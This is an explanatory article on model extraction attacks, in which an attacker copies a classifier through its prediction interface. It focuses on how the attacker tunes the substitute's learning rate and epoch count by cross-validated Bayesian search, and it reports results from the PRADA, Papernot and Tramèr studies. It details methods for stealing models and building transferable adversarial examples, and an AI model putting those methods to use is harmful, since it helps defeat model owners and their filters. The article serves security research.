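# Hyperparameter search in model extraction attacks

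## How a model is copied through its prediction interface

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine learning model from its answers to queries. The target model usually runs on a company's servers, and customers reach it only through a prediction interface. They send an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and get back a label or a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. An attacker who stores enough of these answers can use them to train a second model, called the substitute model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on language models and on components of self-driving cars. Most early experiments were on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes.

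Copying can harm a model's owner. When *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the commercial services of the day, Google let model owners charge other users for predictions, at no less than $0.50 per 1,000 queries. An attacker who has a copy no longer needs to pay for predictions. The attacker can also experiment on the copy in private, which helps anyone who wants to get spam or malware past a filter.

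Some models can be copied without any training. A logistic regression with d input features returns the probability σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), w holds d weights and β is a single number. Inverting σ turns each answer into a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to recover such models. Neural networks give non-linear equations, which are harder to solve. The same team solved them approximately by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train ordinary networks, which may stop at a model that doesn't quite match the target. An attacker who uses it has to choose training settings, such as the learning rate.

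### The extraction loop

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a paper on carrying out and detecting extraction, describes the attack on a neural network as a loop. The attacker first gathers seed samples, a few natural examples of whatever the target classifies, and has the target label them. The attacker then chooses the substitute's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and its hyperparameters, the training settings that are fixed before training starts. The attacker trains the substitute on the labelled seeds, uses it to generate synthetic samples, and sends those to the target for labelling. The attacker adds the newly labelled samples to the training set and trains again, repeating the process until the query budget runs out.

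An attack by Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, shows the loop at work. Their target was a reader of handwritten digits that an online service, MetaMind, had trained for them without disclosing how. For one set of seeds they drew 100 digits themselves with a laptop trackpad, ten of each. To make a synthetic sample from an existing sample x, they computed

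x_new = x + λ · sgn(J(x)[label]),

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the substitute's outputs with respect to each pixel, and [label] picks out the derivatives for the class that the target had assigned to x. Every pixel with a non-zero derivative thus moves up or down by the same small step λ (0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), in a direction along which the substitute's output is changing. The idea is that more labels are worth having there. The team had also tried picking new points with random noise, and those substitutes failed to learn.

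Each round doubles the training set, so n seeds become n·2^ρ samples after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, six rounds give 6,400 samples. Over those six rounds, the substitute's accuracy on real test digits rose from 18.70% to 67.00%. (Papernot's team call each round a "substitute training epoch", which is different from the ordinary epoch defined below.) Juuti and colleagues ran ten rounds, reaching 102,400 samples. Their attacker chooses the training settings once, after the target has labelled the seeds and before any synthetic sample exists, and keeps them in every later round. Settings chosen with 100 samples are therefore still used when the training set is a thousand times larger.

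### What the learning rate and the epoch count do

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights w so as to reduce a loss L(w), a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels. The basic update is

w ← w − η∇L(w).

The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, training computes the gradient on a batch, a small portion of the training set, and updates the weights after each batch. An epoch is one pass through all the batches.

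A learning rate that is too low leaves training unfinished when the epochs run out, and one that is too high overshoots the minimum. Both problems appear even with a single weight. Take L(w) = w², which has its minimum at w = 0, and start at w = 1. The gradient is 2w, so each update at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.01 the factor is 0.98, so w is still 0.82 after ten updates and takes 228 to fall below 0.01. With η = 0.5 one update reaches the minimum. With η = 1.1 the factor is −1.2, so every update crosses the minimum and lands farther away, and after ten updates w is about 6.2. The low rate still works if the attacker can train for more epochs, so it makes sense to choose the learning rate and the number of epochs together.

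A network trained for too few epochs won't fit the data well at any learning rate. Training for too many can cause overfitting, where the network keeps improving on its training samples but gets worse on others. This is a risk early in extraction, when the training set may hold a hundred images and the network may have hundreds of thousands of weights. A substitute that matches the target's labels on those images but predicts them badly on other inputs is of little use to the attacker.

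The effect of a given learning rate η also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. A common optimiser uses momentum. It keeps a running velocity v, updates it by v ← μv − η∇L(w), and then adds v to the weights w. If the gradient stays constant, the steps grow towards η/(1 − μ) times the gradient. At μ = 0.9 that is ten times the step without momentum, so a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum can move the weights about as far as 0.1 without it.

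An epoch count has a similar weakness, because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the size of the training set. Papernot and colleagues trained their own road-sign classifier as a target, on 35,000 images for 50 epochs. With batches of 50 images, that would be 35,000 updates. An attacker who also used 50 epochs but had only 500 seed samples would give the substitute 500 updates, one-seventieth as many.

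### Agreement, accuracy and transferability

Whether a set of training settings works depends on what the attacker wants from the substitute model. Task accuracy is the share of inputs x on which the substitute's label f̂(x) matches the true label y. Agreement is the share on which it matches the target's label f(x), whether or not that label is correct. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) call agreement "fidelity" in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a study of how researchers design and evaluate model extraction attacks.

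The ten invented predictions below, for images that show either a 3 or an 8, pull the two apart.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Target | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Substitute A | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Substitute B | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

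The target misclassifies images 4 and 8. Substitute A makes the same two errors and also misclassifies image 10, so it is correct on 7 of the 10 images and agrees with the target on 9. Substitute B classifies every image correctly, so it agrees with the target on only 8. A is therefore the better copy, even though B is the more accurate classifier. Tramèr and colleagues note in a footnote that a copy can predict the true labels better than its target does and still match the target poorly.

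Simple agreement overstates how well a substitute copies the target when some classes are rare. If the target assigns 95 of 100 images to one class and 5 to another, a substitute that always outputs the common class agrees 95% of the time. Juuti and colleagues therefore report agreement on test images as a macro-averaged F-score. They treat the target's labels as correct, compute 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) for each class, and average the results with equal weight. TP is the number of images the substitute correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of images in the class that it misses. In the example above, the substitute scores 0.97 on the common class and 0 on the rare one, for an average of 0.49.

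Attackers can also use the substitute to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Attackers can easily compute such alterations on a model whose weights they hold, and transferability measures how often alterations designed to fool the substitute also fool the target. Transferability does not always rise with the substitute's accuracy. Against MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues used a substitute that classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.97% for the target, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the images they altered with it. On road signs, alterations from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. Training settings that are adequate for fooling a target may therefore be far from adequate for replacing it.

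### What the attacker knows

Juuti and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the shape of the target model's inputs and outputs and its architecture, including the layer shapes and the activation functions (the non-linear functions that the layers apply). The attacker also knows what the classes stand for and has a few natural samples of each. Juuti and colleagues do not list the learning rate or the number of epochs among the things the attacker knows.

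Papernot and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the target's architecture either and picks one that suits the task. They judge that this choice has a limited effect on transferability, but one of their own comparisons suggests a larger effect. Transferability in that comparison ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% and was highest for the substitute with the target's architecture.

Later work has rarely considered whether an attacker knows the target's training settings. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by what the attacker knows about the target's training data, outputs and architecture. They argue that researchers had overlooked another factor, the use of pre-trained models, but their scheme does not include learning rates or epoch counts. Only a small fraction of the 47 papers explicitly stated their assumptions.

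### Three ways to choose training settings

An attacker can choose the copy's hyperparameters in three ways. Copied settings are the target's own values, which the attacker gets from an insider, a service that discloses them, or a separate attack that infers them. Hand-set settings come from a rule of thumb. Searched settings are the best of several combinations that the attacker tries on samples the target has labelled.

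Tramèr and colleagues consider both known and unknown training settings, although Juuti and colleagues present the team's attack on neural networks as assuming known ones. For the attacks on live services, Tramèr and colleagues took the model class and other hyperparameters from the service or its documentation. This was realistic in 2016, when some services gave users the chosen training parameters along with the model. For cases where such information is missing, they describe a procedure that they call extract-and-test. The attacker collects the target's answers once, for one set of points to extract from and another to test on, then runs the extraction under each candidate assumption and checks which copy disagrees least with the target on the test points. The attacker reuses the stored answers for every candidate, so testing more candidates requires no more queries.

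They used extract-and-test on Amazon's service to check guesses about details missing from the documentation, and concluded that Amazon was fitting a softmax regression, a form of logistic regression for more than two classes. They also used it on support vector machines, which classify a new input by comparing it with stored training examples through a function such as e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The attacker does not know γ, which governs how fast an example's influence fades with distance. With γ found by extract-and-test, the copies reached over 99% agreement with the originals, using 2,050 queries on average. They note that owners typically choose such values by cross-validation over a default range, so an attacker may have only a small range to try.

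This is already a search, but γ is a different kind of quantity from a learning rate. γ appears in the finished model's formula, so a copy with the wrong γ computes a different sort of function. The learning rate is not in the formula. It affects the model only through the final weights, and two different rates may produce models that classify alike.

Papernot and colleagues set their substitutes' hyperparameters by hand. Against MetaMind, they trained each substitute from scratch in every round for 10 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. They cut this to 5 epochs when comparing architectures. MetaMind's training was automatic and hidden from them, so the attack cannot have relied on copied settings. Two targets they trained on their own machine, the road-sign classifier and a digit classifier, are weaker evidence that the attack works without copied settings. They trained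 both for 50 epochs, starting from the same learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, so any substitute trained at 0.01 began with the target's learning rate. They also suggest that an attacker could train substitutes with several architectures and keep whichever fools the target most often, but they do not extend the idea to the learning rate.

In the attack by Juuti and colleagues, the attacker uses cross-validation on the labelled seed samples to choose a learning rate and number of epochs. The attacker then trains the substitute with the combination whose models best predicted the target's labels on held-out seed samples.

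## How cross-validated search chooses a learning rate and an epoch count

An attacker can compare training settings by cross-validation, which uses every labelled image for testing once and for training in the other rounds. The score then draws on all the labelled images, whereas holding back only 20 of them as a test would give a very coarse score. Accuracy on the training images doesn't show which settings are better, because an overfitted substitute also does well on them.

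### k-fold cross-validation

In the standard procedure, as Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, define it, the user splits the samples at random into k subsets of about equal size, called folds, and trains k models. Model i trains on every fold except fold i and is then tested on fold i. The score of the training settings H is the average over the folds:

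S(H) = (1/k) · Σᵢ (share of samples x in fold i for which f̂ᵢ(x) matches the label of x),

where f̂ᵢ is the model trained under H without fold i. With 100 seed samples and k = 5, each model trains on 80 images and predicts the other 20. If the five models match 17, 16, 18, 15 and 17 labels, the score is 83%.

After picking the settings, the attacker discards the five models and trains a new one on all 100 images. Cawley and Talbot note that the score is a slightly pessimistic estimate for this final model, because it has more training data than any of the five. Raising k narrows this gap in training data but requires more training, up to 100 runs per candidate when k = 100.

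### What the score measures

Cross-validation usually compares predictions with true labels. An attacker has only the labels that the target model returned for the seed samples, so the score estimates agreement with the target. The search therefore favours settings that reproduce the target's behaviour, including its mistakes.

Agreement and accuracy can differ only on inputs that the target gets wrong, so if the target errs on a share e of inputs, the two figures lie within e of each other. The targets that Juuti and colleagues trained reached about 98% accuracy on test digits and 95% on test road signs, which limits the difference to about 2 and 5 percentage points on such images. An attacker may care more about accuracy than agreement. *First to Possess His Statistics* (2021) mentions one such motive, using the copy to build a better service. Agreement is a good stand-in for accuracy as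 long as the target is accurate. The score does not measure transferability, so an attacker who mainly wants to fool the target has to hope that settings which copy it well also produce alterations that transfer.

Like the extract-and-test procedure of Tramèr and colleagues, the search reuses stored answers and needs no new queries, so an attacker could try 300 candidates instead of 30 without the target's owner seeing any extra traffic. But extract-and-test sets some points aside for testing only. With just 100 labelled images, rotating the folds makes better use of the data because each image is used for both training and testing.

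### Thirty candidates and 150 trainings

Juuti and colleagues present their search as Algorithm 2 of the PRADA paper. Each candidate pairs a learning rate between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² with an epoch count between 10 and 320. The attacker splits the labelled seeds into five folds once and uses the same split for every candidate. To score a candidate, the attacker trains a substitute with fresh random weights on four folds and measures its accuracy on the fifth. The attacker repeats this with each fold held out in turn and averages the five results. Training uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each update to help prevent overfitting.

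The first four candidates are the corners of the range:

- learning rate 0.0001, 10 epochs
- learning rate 0.0001, 320 epochs
- learning rate 0.01, 10 epochs
- learning rate 0.01, 320 epochs

Papernot and colleagues had set a learning rate of 0.01 and 10 epochs by hand, so the search always includes their pair. Candidates 5 to 15 are random points inside the range. For candidates 16 to 30, the attacker fits a Gaussian process to all the scores so far. This statistical model predicts the score of any untried pair and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The attacker tries the pair with the highest sum of prediction and standard deviation, then refits the model with the new score included. After 30 candidates, which take 150 trainings, the attacker uses the pair with the best score to train the substitute on all the seeds.

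### Why the search uses a log scale

A learning rate multiplies the gradient, so the effect of changing it depends on the ratio between the old and new values. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 doubles each step, while raising it by the same amount from 0.0099 to 0.01 lengthens each step by about 1%. If the attacker drew learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 0.01, only about 9% would fall below 0.001, compared with half when the draws are even on a log scale.

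To sample a learning rate on a log scale, the attacker draws a number u uniformly between −4 and −2 and uses 10ᵘ. For example, u = −3.3 gives a learning rate of about 0.0005. The attacker samples epoch counts similarly. The range from 10 to 320 spans five doublings, and its midpoint is about 57 epochs on a log scale, compared with 165 on an ordinary scale.

The attacker still has to choose the range by hand, and the search can't return anything outside it. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) drew learning rates for their networks on a log scale from 0.001 to 10, which overlaps with PRADA's range only between 0.001 and 0.01. Juuti and colleagues trained their targets with an initial learning rate of 0.001, the midpoint of their attacker's range on a log scale. An attacker with less experience of such networks might have started with a wider range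 and needed more candidates to cover it.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

The simplest way to choose candidates is a grid, which combines every chosen learning rate with every chosen epoch count. For example, five learning rates (0.0001, 0.00032, 0.001, 0.0032 and 0.01) and six epoch counts (10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320) give 30 candidates. A grid covers two settings well but becomes unworkable with many, because the number of candidates is the product of the number of values for each setting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of six settings and 60 candidates, which allows only about two values per setting.

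Random search draws each candidate independently, so 60 candidates test 60 different values of every setting. This helps when only a few settings matter and nobody knows in advance which ones. When Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of networks on eight image datasets, eight random candidates did as well as or better than grids that averaged 100 candidates. Random search is also easy to extend, because the user can draw more candidates, while refining a grid means planning it again (*Hyperparameter Optimization*, 2021). But it has no natural stopping point and can leave gaps (*Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, 2026).

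These advantages are small in PRADA's search, which tunes only two settings, both likely to affect the result. Bergstra and Bengio describe grid search as reliable in one or two dimensions.

Bayesian search uses the scores obtained so far to choose which settings to try next. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) argues that this extra calculation is worthwhile when each score requires training a whole model. The method uses a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings get similar scores. In one common version, the correlation between the scores of two candidates is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between them after scaling each setting, so the correlation falls from 1 toward 0 as the candidates get farther apart.

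For example, suppose the attacker expects a typical candidate to score 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the first one tried scores 0.80. If the scores contain no noise, an untried candidate whose score has correlation ρ with the first candidate's score has a predicted score of 0.60 + 0.20ρ and a standard deviation of 0.15·√(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation with the tried candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Sum |
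|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the same settings) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 0.0 (far away) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The sum is highest at a correlation of 0.8, so the next candidate is near the good one but not right beside it. If that candidate scores badly, the predicted scores around it fall and the rule selects the next candidate from elsewhere.

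Snoek and colleagues write the general rule with a weight κ on the standard deviation, and PRADA's version sets κ to 1. Raising κ makes the search try more untested parts of the range instead of staying close to candidates that have already scored well. The rule comes from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), which contrasts it with picking points purely to reduce uncertainty, which wastes trials where no maximum is likely. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still describes the rule as a standard baseline. Snoek and colleagues preferred a different rule, expected improvement, partly because it has no weight to tune. Their method needed fewer than half as many evaluations as another adaptive search in two tests, including one on a digit classifier with four settings, among them the learning rate and the number of epochs.

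Juuti and colleagues chose Bayesian search because they consider it more efficient than grid or random search. Their experiments compare searched settings with copied and hand-set ones, but not with settings found by a grid or purely random search. With only two hyperparameters and 30 candidates, the five-by-six grid above would probably have done about as well. Trying a reasonable spread of settings and scoring them against the target's labels matters more for the attack than the choice of search method.

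### How noisy the scores are

A score from 100 images is a rough estimate. If a candidate's true agreement is p and the n test predictions are independent, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.83 and n = 100, this is 3.8 points, so the range within two standard errors is about 75% to 91%. An agreement of 83% is realistic for this attack, since Juuti and colleagues report 82.9% on test digits for a substitute trained on 100 seeds with searched settings. With a single held-out set of 20 images, the standard error would be 8.4 points.

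The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula leaves out the variation from training the models. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, studied this problem in brain imaging, where datasets also often have only about 100 samples. The simple formula gave bounds of about ±7 points, but the errors in real imaging data reached at least ±10. He also ran a simulation in which he trained classifiers on small datasets and compared their cross-validated scores with their accuracy on 10,000 new samples. With 100 samples, the errors were about as large as in the imaging data. The attacker can't reliably estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the five fold results either, because the folds share most of their training data. *Cross-validation* (2021) cites an earlier result that a single run gives no unbiased estimate of the standard error.

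Testing all the candidates on the same images makes their scores somewhat easier to compare, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for another. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one candidate matches the target on 83 and another on 80. The first alone matches it on eight images, the second alone on five, and on the other 87 they both match it or both fail to. If the two are equally good, each of those 13 images could have favoured either one, and the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 points. The three-point gap is smaller than that. If each candidate had been tested on a different 100 images, the standard deviation would have been about 5.5 points.

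Choosing the highest of 30 scores adds an upward bias. Suppose all 30 candidates have a true agreement of 83% and their errors are independent and roughly normal. The largest error averages about two standard deviations, or 7.7 points, so the winner would typically score nearly 91%. Because the candidates share test images, their errors are partly correlated. If half the variance is common to all of them, the expected excess falls to 5.4 points. The winning score is therefore not a reliable forecast of how well the finished substitute will agree with the target.

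Searching too long can also make the chosen settings worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 samples and tuned a classifier on each by minimising its four-fold cross-validation error. That error fell throughout, but the average error on new data fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning started to fit random quirks of the sample. Their tuning adjusted a separate scale for each input feature by continuous optimisation, so it can overfit more easily than a search that runs 30 trials of a learning rate and an epoch count.

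### Why a noisy choice often does little harm

The attacker needs to end up with good settings but doesn't need to know how good they are. Picking the worse of two candidates loses no more than the true difference between them, which is small when they are easy to confuse. Suppose the score difference between two candidates has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If one is truly better by one point, the attacker picks the wrong one about 39% of the time and loses 0.4 points on average. If the true gap is three points, the error rate is about 20% and the average loss is 0.6 points. If the gap is ten points, the attacker almost never picks the wrong one.

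With 30 candidates, the search has more chances to pick a worse one by mistake. On a rough calculation, the average loss can reach about three points in an unfavourable case, where the best candidate is four or five points better than each of the other 29. The loss is much smaller when several candidates are nearly as good as the best.

Several candidates will probably be good, because the learning rate and the number of epochs can partly make up for each other. In the one-weight example with loss w², n updates at a small learning rate η multiply the starting weight by (1 − 2η)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−2ηn). This approximation depends only on the product ηn, so 80 epochs at 0.002 end up almost where 160 epochs at 0.001 do. On a chart with log scales on both axes, pairs with the same product lie on a straight line. A real network follows this pattern only loosely, but good settings are likely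 to form a band across the range.

Bergstra and Bengio similarly found that, on a version of the handwritten-digit data, searches with four or eight random candidates often did as well as much larger ones. They infer from this that roughly a quarter to an eighth of the settings they considered gave the best performance. If good settings fill an eighth of PRADA's range, the 11 random candidates tried before the Gaussian process proposes any will include at least one good setting with probability 1 − (7/8)¹¹, or about 77%.

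That evidence applies only partly to an attacker, because Bergstra and Bengio trained on 10,000 digits rather than 100 and tuned seven settings. The learning rate mattered on all their datasets. On two harder ones, the results still varied considerably after 16 or 32 candidates, which suggests that good settings occupy a smaller part of the search space. A noisy search is therefore less of a worry on simple digits than on an unfamiliar, harder task.

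### Settings chosen on a small set and used on a large one

The attacker keeps the winning settings as the training set grows from 100 samples to 102,400, so the same epoch count produces far more updates. With 80 epochs and batches of 50 images, the substitute gets 160 updates on the seeds and 163,840 in the last round. A learning rate high enough to train the substitute in 160 updates may be too high for the longer run, and a large number of epochs gives the network more opportunity to overfit. Juuti and colleagues suggest that dropout helps prevent overfitting.

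The attacker could repeat the search after a few rounds without more queries, because the target has already labelled the synthetic samples. Algorithm 1 of the PRADA paper, which describes the whole attack, does not repeat the search. Doing so would take more computation, and the attacker would have to keep each image in the same fold as the synthetic samples made from it. Otherwise, the substitute could score well on a test image by memorising near-copies of it in the training folds.

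### Near-duplicate seeds

The same problem can arise among natural seed samples. Bergstra and Bengio state that cross-validation depends on test samples being independent of the training data. The road-sign dataset in the PRADA experiments contains sequences of up to 30 photographs of one physical sign, taken from different distances and angles. Juuti and colleagues kept each sign in only one of their three datasets, which they used to train the target, supply the attacker and test the result. However, they do not mention a similar rule for dividing the attacker's own seeds into the five folds.

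The attacker's seeds came from a pool of 2,580 photographs covering 43 classes, an average of 60 per class. If the sequences are complete, each class has only about two physical signs. With ten seeds per class, almost every photograph in a test fold would then have another view of the same sign in the training folds. The substitute could recognise the particular sign, with its background and lighting, and score higher than it would on new signs.

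When photographs of the same sign are split across folds, the scores probably favour settings that encourage memorisation, such as long training, because memorising one view of a sign helps with other views of it. This can change the ranking of candidates as well as raise their scores. An attacker can avoid this by keeping all photographs of a sign in the same fold. Varoquaux notes that brain-imaging researchers take a similar precaution when they hold out all the data from one subject or one scanning run at a time. Grouping the photographs this way needs no further queries, but the attacker has to know which ones show the same sign.

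## Whether the copy needs the target's own settings

Even an attacker who knew the target's learning rate and epoch count would have to decide whether to use them. The owner chose those values for one network and one dataset. The attacker has different data, usually much less of it, and may have a different goal for the copy.

### What good settings depend on

Owners usually train on labels that people supplied, some of which are wrong. A network that trains for long enough learns the wrong labels too, so the owner has a reason to stop early. The attacker trains on the target's labels, which are all correct when the goal is to agree with the target. Long training can therefore suit a copy even where it would have harmed the original. However, the small number of seed samples makes overfitting more likely, which favors shorter training. These considerations don't determine the best values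 for the attacker, but they leave little reason to expect them to match the owner's.

Whether the copy needs the target's settings also depends on what the copy is for. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) examines how long to train a network used only to produce adversarial examples that fool other networks. An 18-layer image network was saved at successive epochs, and altered images made with each version were tested on a range of targets. Transfer was best between epochs 30 and 35, or between 60 and 65, depending on the model, while the fully trained versions came between epochs 80 and 89. The pattern held at learning rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 and at batch sizes from 32 to 512. An attacker who wants to fool the target would therefore do better with an earlier version than the one an owner would keep for accuracy. These networks were trained without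 any outputs from a target, so the epoch counts don't carry over to extraction.

Training a copy with the target's settings might still make it resemble the target more closely on inputs that neither has seen. Many different networks can fit the same training samples, and the learning rate and length of training influence which of them the training reaches. In an early version of the PRADA paper, Juuti and colleagues wrote that the most effective way to reproduce a model's decisions is to obtain the same training data and apply the same training strategy.

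Attackers rarely have the target's training data. The team tried to approximate it by moving synthetic samples towards the centre of their class, where they expected the target's training images to lie. The substitutes did poorly on both agreement and transferability. The experiment did not test the settings, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the data, because the same learning rate and epoch count train a model differently when the data are different.

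### The same epoch count on a smaller training set

The same number of epochs gives the target far more weight updates than a substitute. If every run uses batches of 100 images, a target that trains on 54,000 images gets 540 updates per epoch, while a substitute with 100 seed samples gets one. The table below compares the target with substitutes trained for 10 epochs (the hand-set rule of Papernot and colleagues), 100 epochs (the target's own count) and 320 epochs (the longest training that PRADA's search allows).

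| Training run | Images | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 54,000 | 100 | 54,000 |
| Hand-set, seeds only | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Copied, seeds only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Longest in the search range, seeds only | 100 | 320 | 320 |
| Hand-set, last round | 102,400 | 10 | 10,240 |
| Copied, last round | 102,400 | 100 | 102,400 |
| Longest in the search range, last round | 102,400 | 320 | 327,680 |

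To match the target's number of updates on the 100 seeds, the attacker would need to train for 54,000 epochs, and the network would see each image 54,000 times instead of 100. On a training set smaller than the target's, the attacker can't match both the number of updates and the number of passes over each image, and it isn't obvious which to match. With copied settings, the substitute gets fewer updates than the target at first, but the gap shrinks as synthetic samples accumulate. The two get about the same number once the substitute's training set reaches 54,000 images, between the ninth and tenth rounds, and after that the substitute gets more.

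A learning rate is just as hard to carry over without the rest of the training recipe. Juuti and colleagues trained their targets with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient stays at a constant value g, Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate η per update, regardless of g. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale the gradient, moves it by ηg. With η = 0.001 and g = 0.01, Adam moves the weight by 0.001 and SGD by 0.00001, a hundred times less. An attacker who copied the 0.001 but trained with SGD would therefore take steps of a different size from the target's. The team also halved the targets' learning rate whenever progress levelled off, so copying only the starting value would leave out part of the recipe.

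### Searched settings against hand-set settings

Juuti and colleagues compared the three ways of choosing settings on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German road signs). They trained both target models for 100 epochs with Adam, starting at a learning rate of 0.001. The attacker had ten seed samples per class, or 100 digits and 430 road signs in total. Runs with hand-set settings followed the ten-epoch rule of Papernot and colleagues, and runs with searched settings used Algorithm 2.

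Besides agreement, the team measured targeted transferability. The attacker picks a class and alters an image so that the substitute assigns it to that class. The attack succeeds only if the target also assigns the image to that class, which is harder to achieve than just any wrong answer.

The table below gives the results for hand-set and searched settings, with the seed-only figures taken before the attacker sent any synthetic queries.

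| Measure | Digits, hand-set | Digits, searched | Road signs, hand-set | Road signs, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, seeds only | 40.0% | 82.9% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Agreement, about 100,000 queries | 95.1% | 96.1% | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| Targeted transferability, about 100,000 queries | 10.6% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 59.2% |

When trained on the seeds alone, the hand-set substitutes barely learned anything. Random guessing among the 43 road-sign classes would score about 2%, not far below the 4.8% in the table. With the batch size assumed above, ten epochs give 50 updates on 430 road-sign images and ten updates on 100 digits. The searched substitutes learned from the same labelled images, so the gap of 43 points on digits and 27 on road signs comes entirely from how they were trained.

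On digits, the gap in agreement narrows to about one point by the end of the attack, with disagreements a fifth lower at 3.9% rather than 4.9%. That gap is larger than the random choice of test images would produce, since the standard error of a figure near 95% on 10,000 images is about 0.2 points. But variation between training runs could account for some of it, and the difference would matter to few attackers who wanted a digit classifier.

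On road signs the gap stays wide, at 22.7 points. The synthetic samples are a likelier cause than too few updates in the last round, which can't explain the gap because the hand-set substitute gets over 10,000 updates by then. The attacker computes the samples from the substitute's derivatives, which are a poor guide when the substitute agrees with the target on one sign in twenty. Bad settings in the first round would then spoil the data for later rounds. On digits, where the hand-set substitute starts at 40.0%, the attack can recover.

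In slides for a 2019 conference, Juuti and colleagues add their improvements to Papernot and colleagues' attack one at a time. They start with the hyperparameter search, then add a new way to make synthetic samples, and then a better step size for it.

| Attack | Digits, agreement | Digits, targeted | Signs, agreement | Signs, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
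| With the search added | 96.1% | 28.2% | 39.6% | 59.2% |
| With new synthetic samples added | 96.1% | 32.9% | 62.5% | 76.0% |
| With a better step size added | 97.9% | 39.3% | 62.5% | 84.4% |

The search accounts for half of the total gain in agreement on road signs and about 60% of the gain in targeted transferability on digits. Taking the steps in a different order could have changed these shares, since good settings and good synthetic samples probably make each other more effective. Even so, the search raised three of the four measures more than any other single step did.

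### How much of the gain comes from longer training

A large gain over hand-set settings might mean that the attacker needs a careful search, or only that ten epochs are too few. The early version of the PRADA paper makes the second explanation more plausible. In it, Juuti and colleagues trained every substitute for 200 epochs and varied the number of seed samples. On digits, agreement rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of seeds, from about 75% with 50 seeds to about 90% with 200. Interpolating gives a little over 82% for 100 seeds, close to the 82.9% that the search later reached with that number. On road signs, the 200-epoch substitutes reached about 25–35% with 430 seeds, compared with 32.0% for the search.

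The comparison is rough because the early experiments used different targets, different data splits and several training methods, some of which used the target's probabilities as well as its labels. Still, the match on both tasks suggests that an attacker would have got most of the search's benefit at the seed stage just by training for 200 epochs. The same version of the paper has another sign of how much training length mattered. A substitute trained for 200 epochs on 50 digits, with no synthetic samples, agreed with the target more often than one trained by Papernot and colleagues' rule, which reached 70.7% agreement after 3,200 queries. In their slides, the team ask why earlier attackers trained so briefly and report no benefit from brief training.

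The targets in the early version had trained for 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, so these substitutes did not copy the target's epoch count either. The search still has one advantage over a fixed 200 epochs, because the attacker doesn't need to know beforehand that 200 is a good number. The slides make this point about hand-picked settings, which need adjusting for each new dataset.

### Searched settings against copied settings

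The two results tables report gains only over hand-set settings, so they don't show whether the attacker would have done better with the target's own values. Juuti and colleagues address that question with a chart for digits that compares each kind of settings over the course of the attack. Searched settings start with higher agreement on test images, but all the setups finish at the same level. Average run times on digits were 4.5 minutes with hand-set settings, 18 minutes with settings copied from the target and 26 minutes with searched settings.

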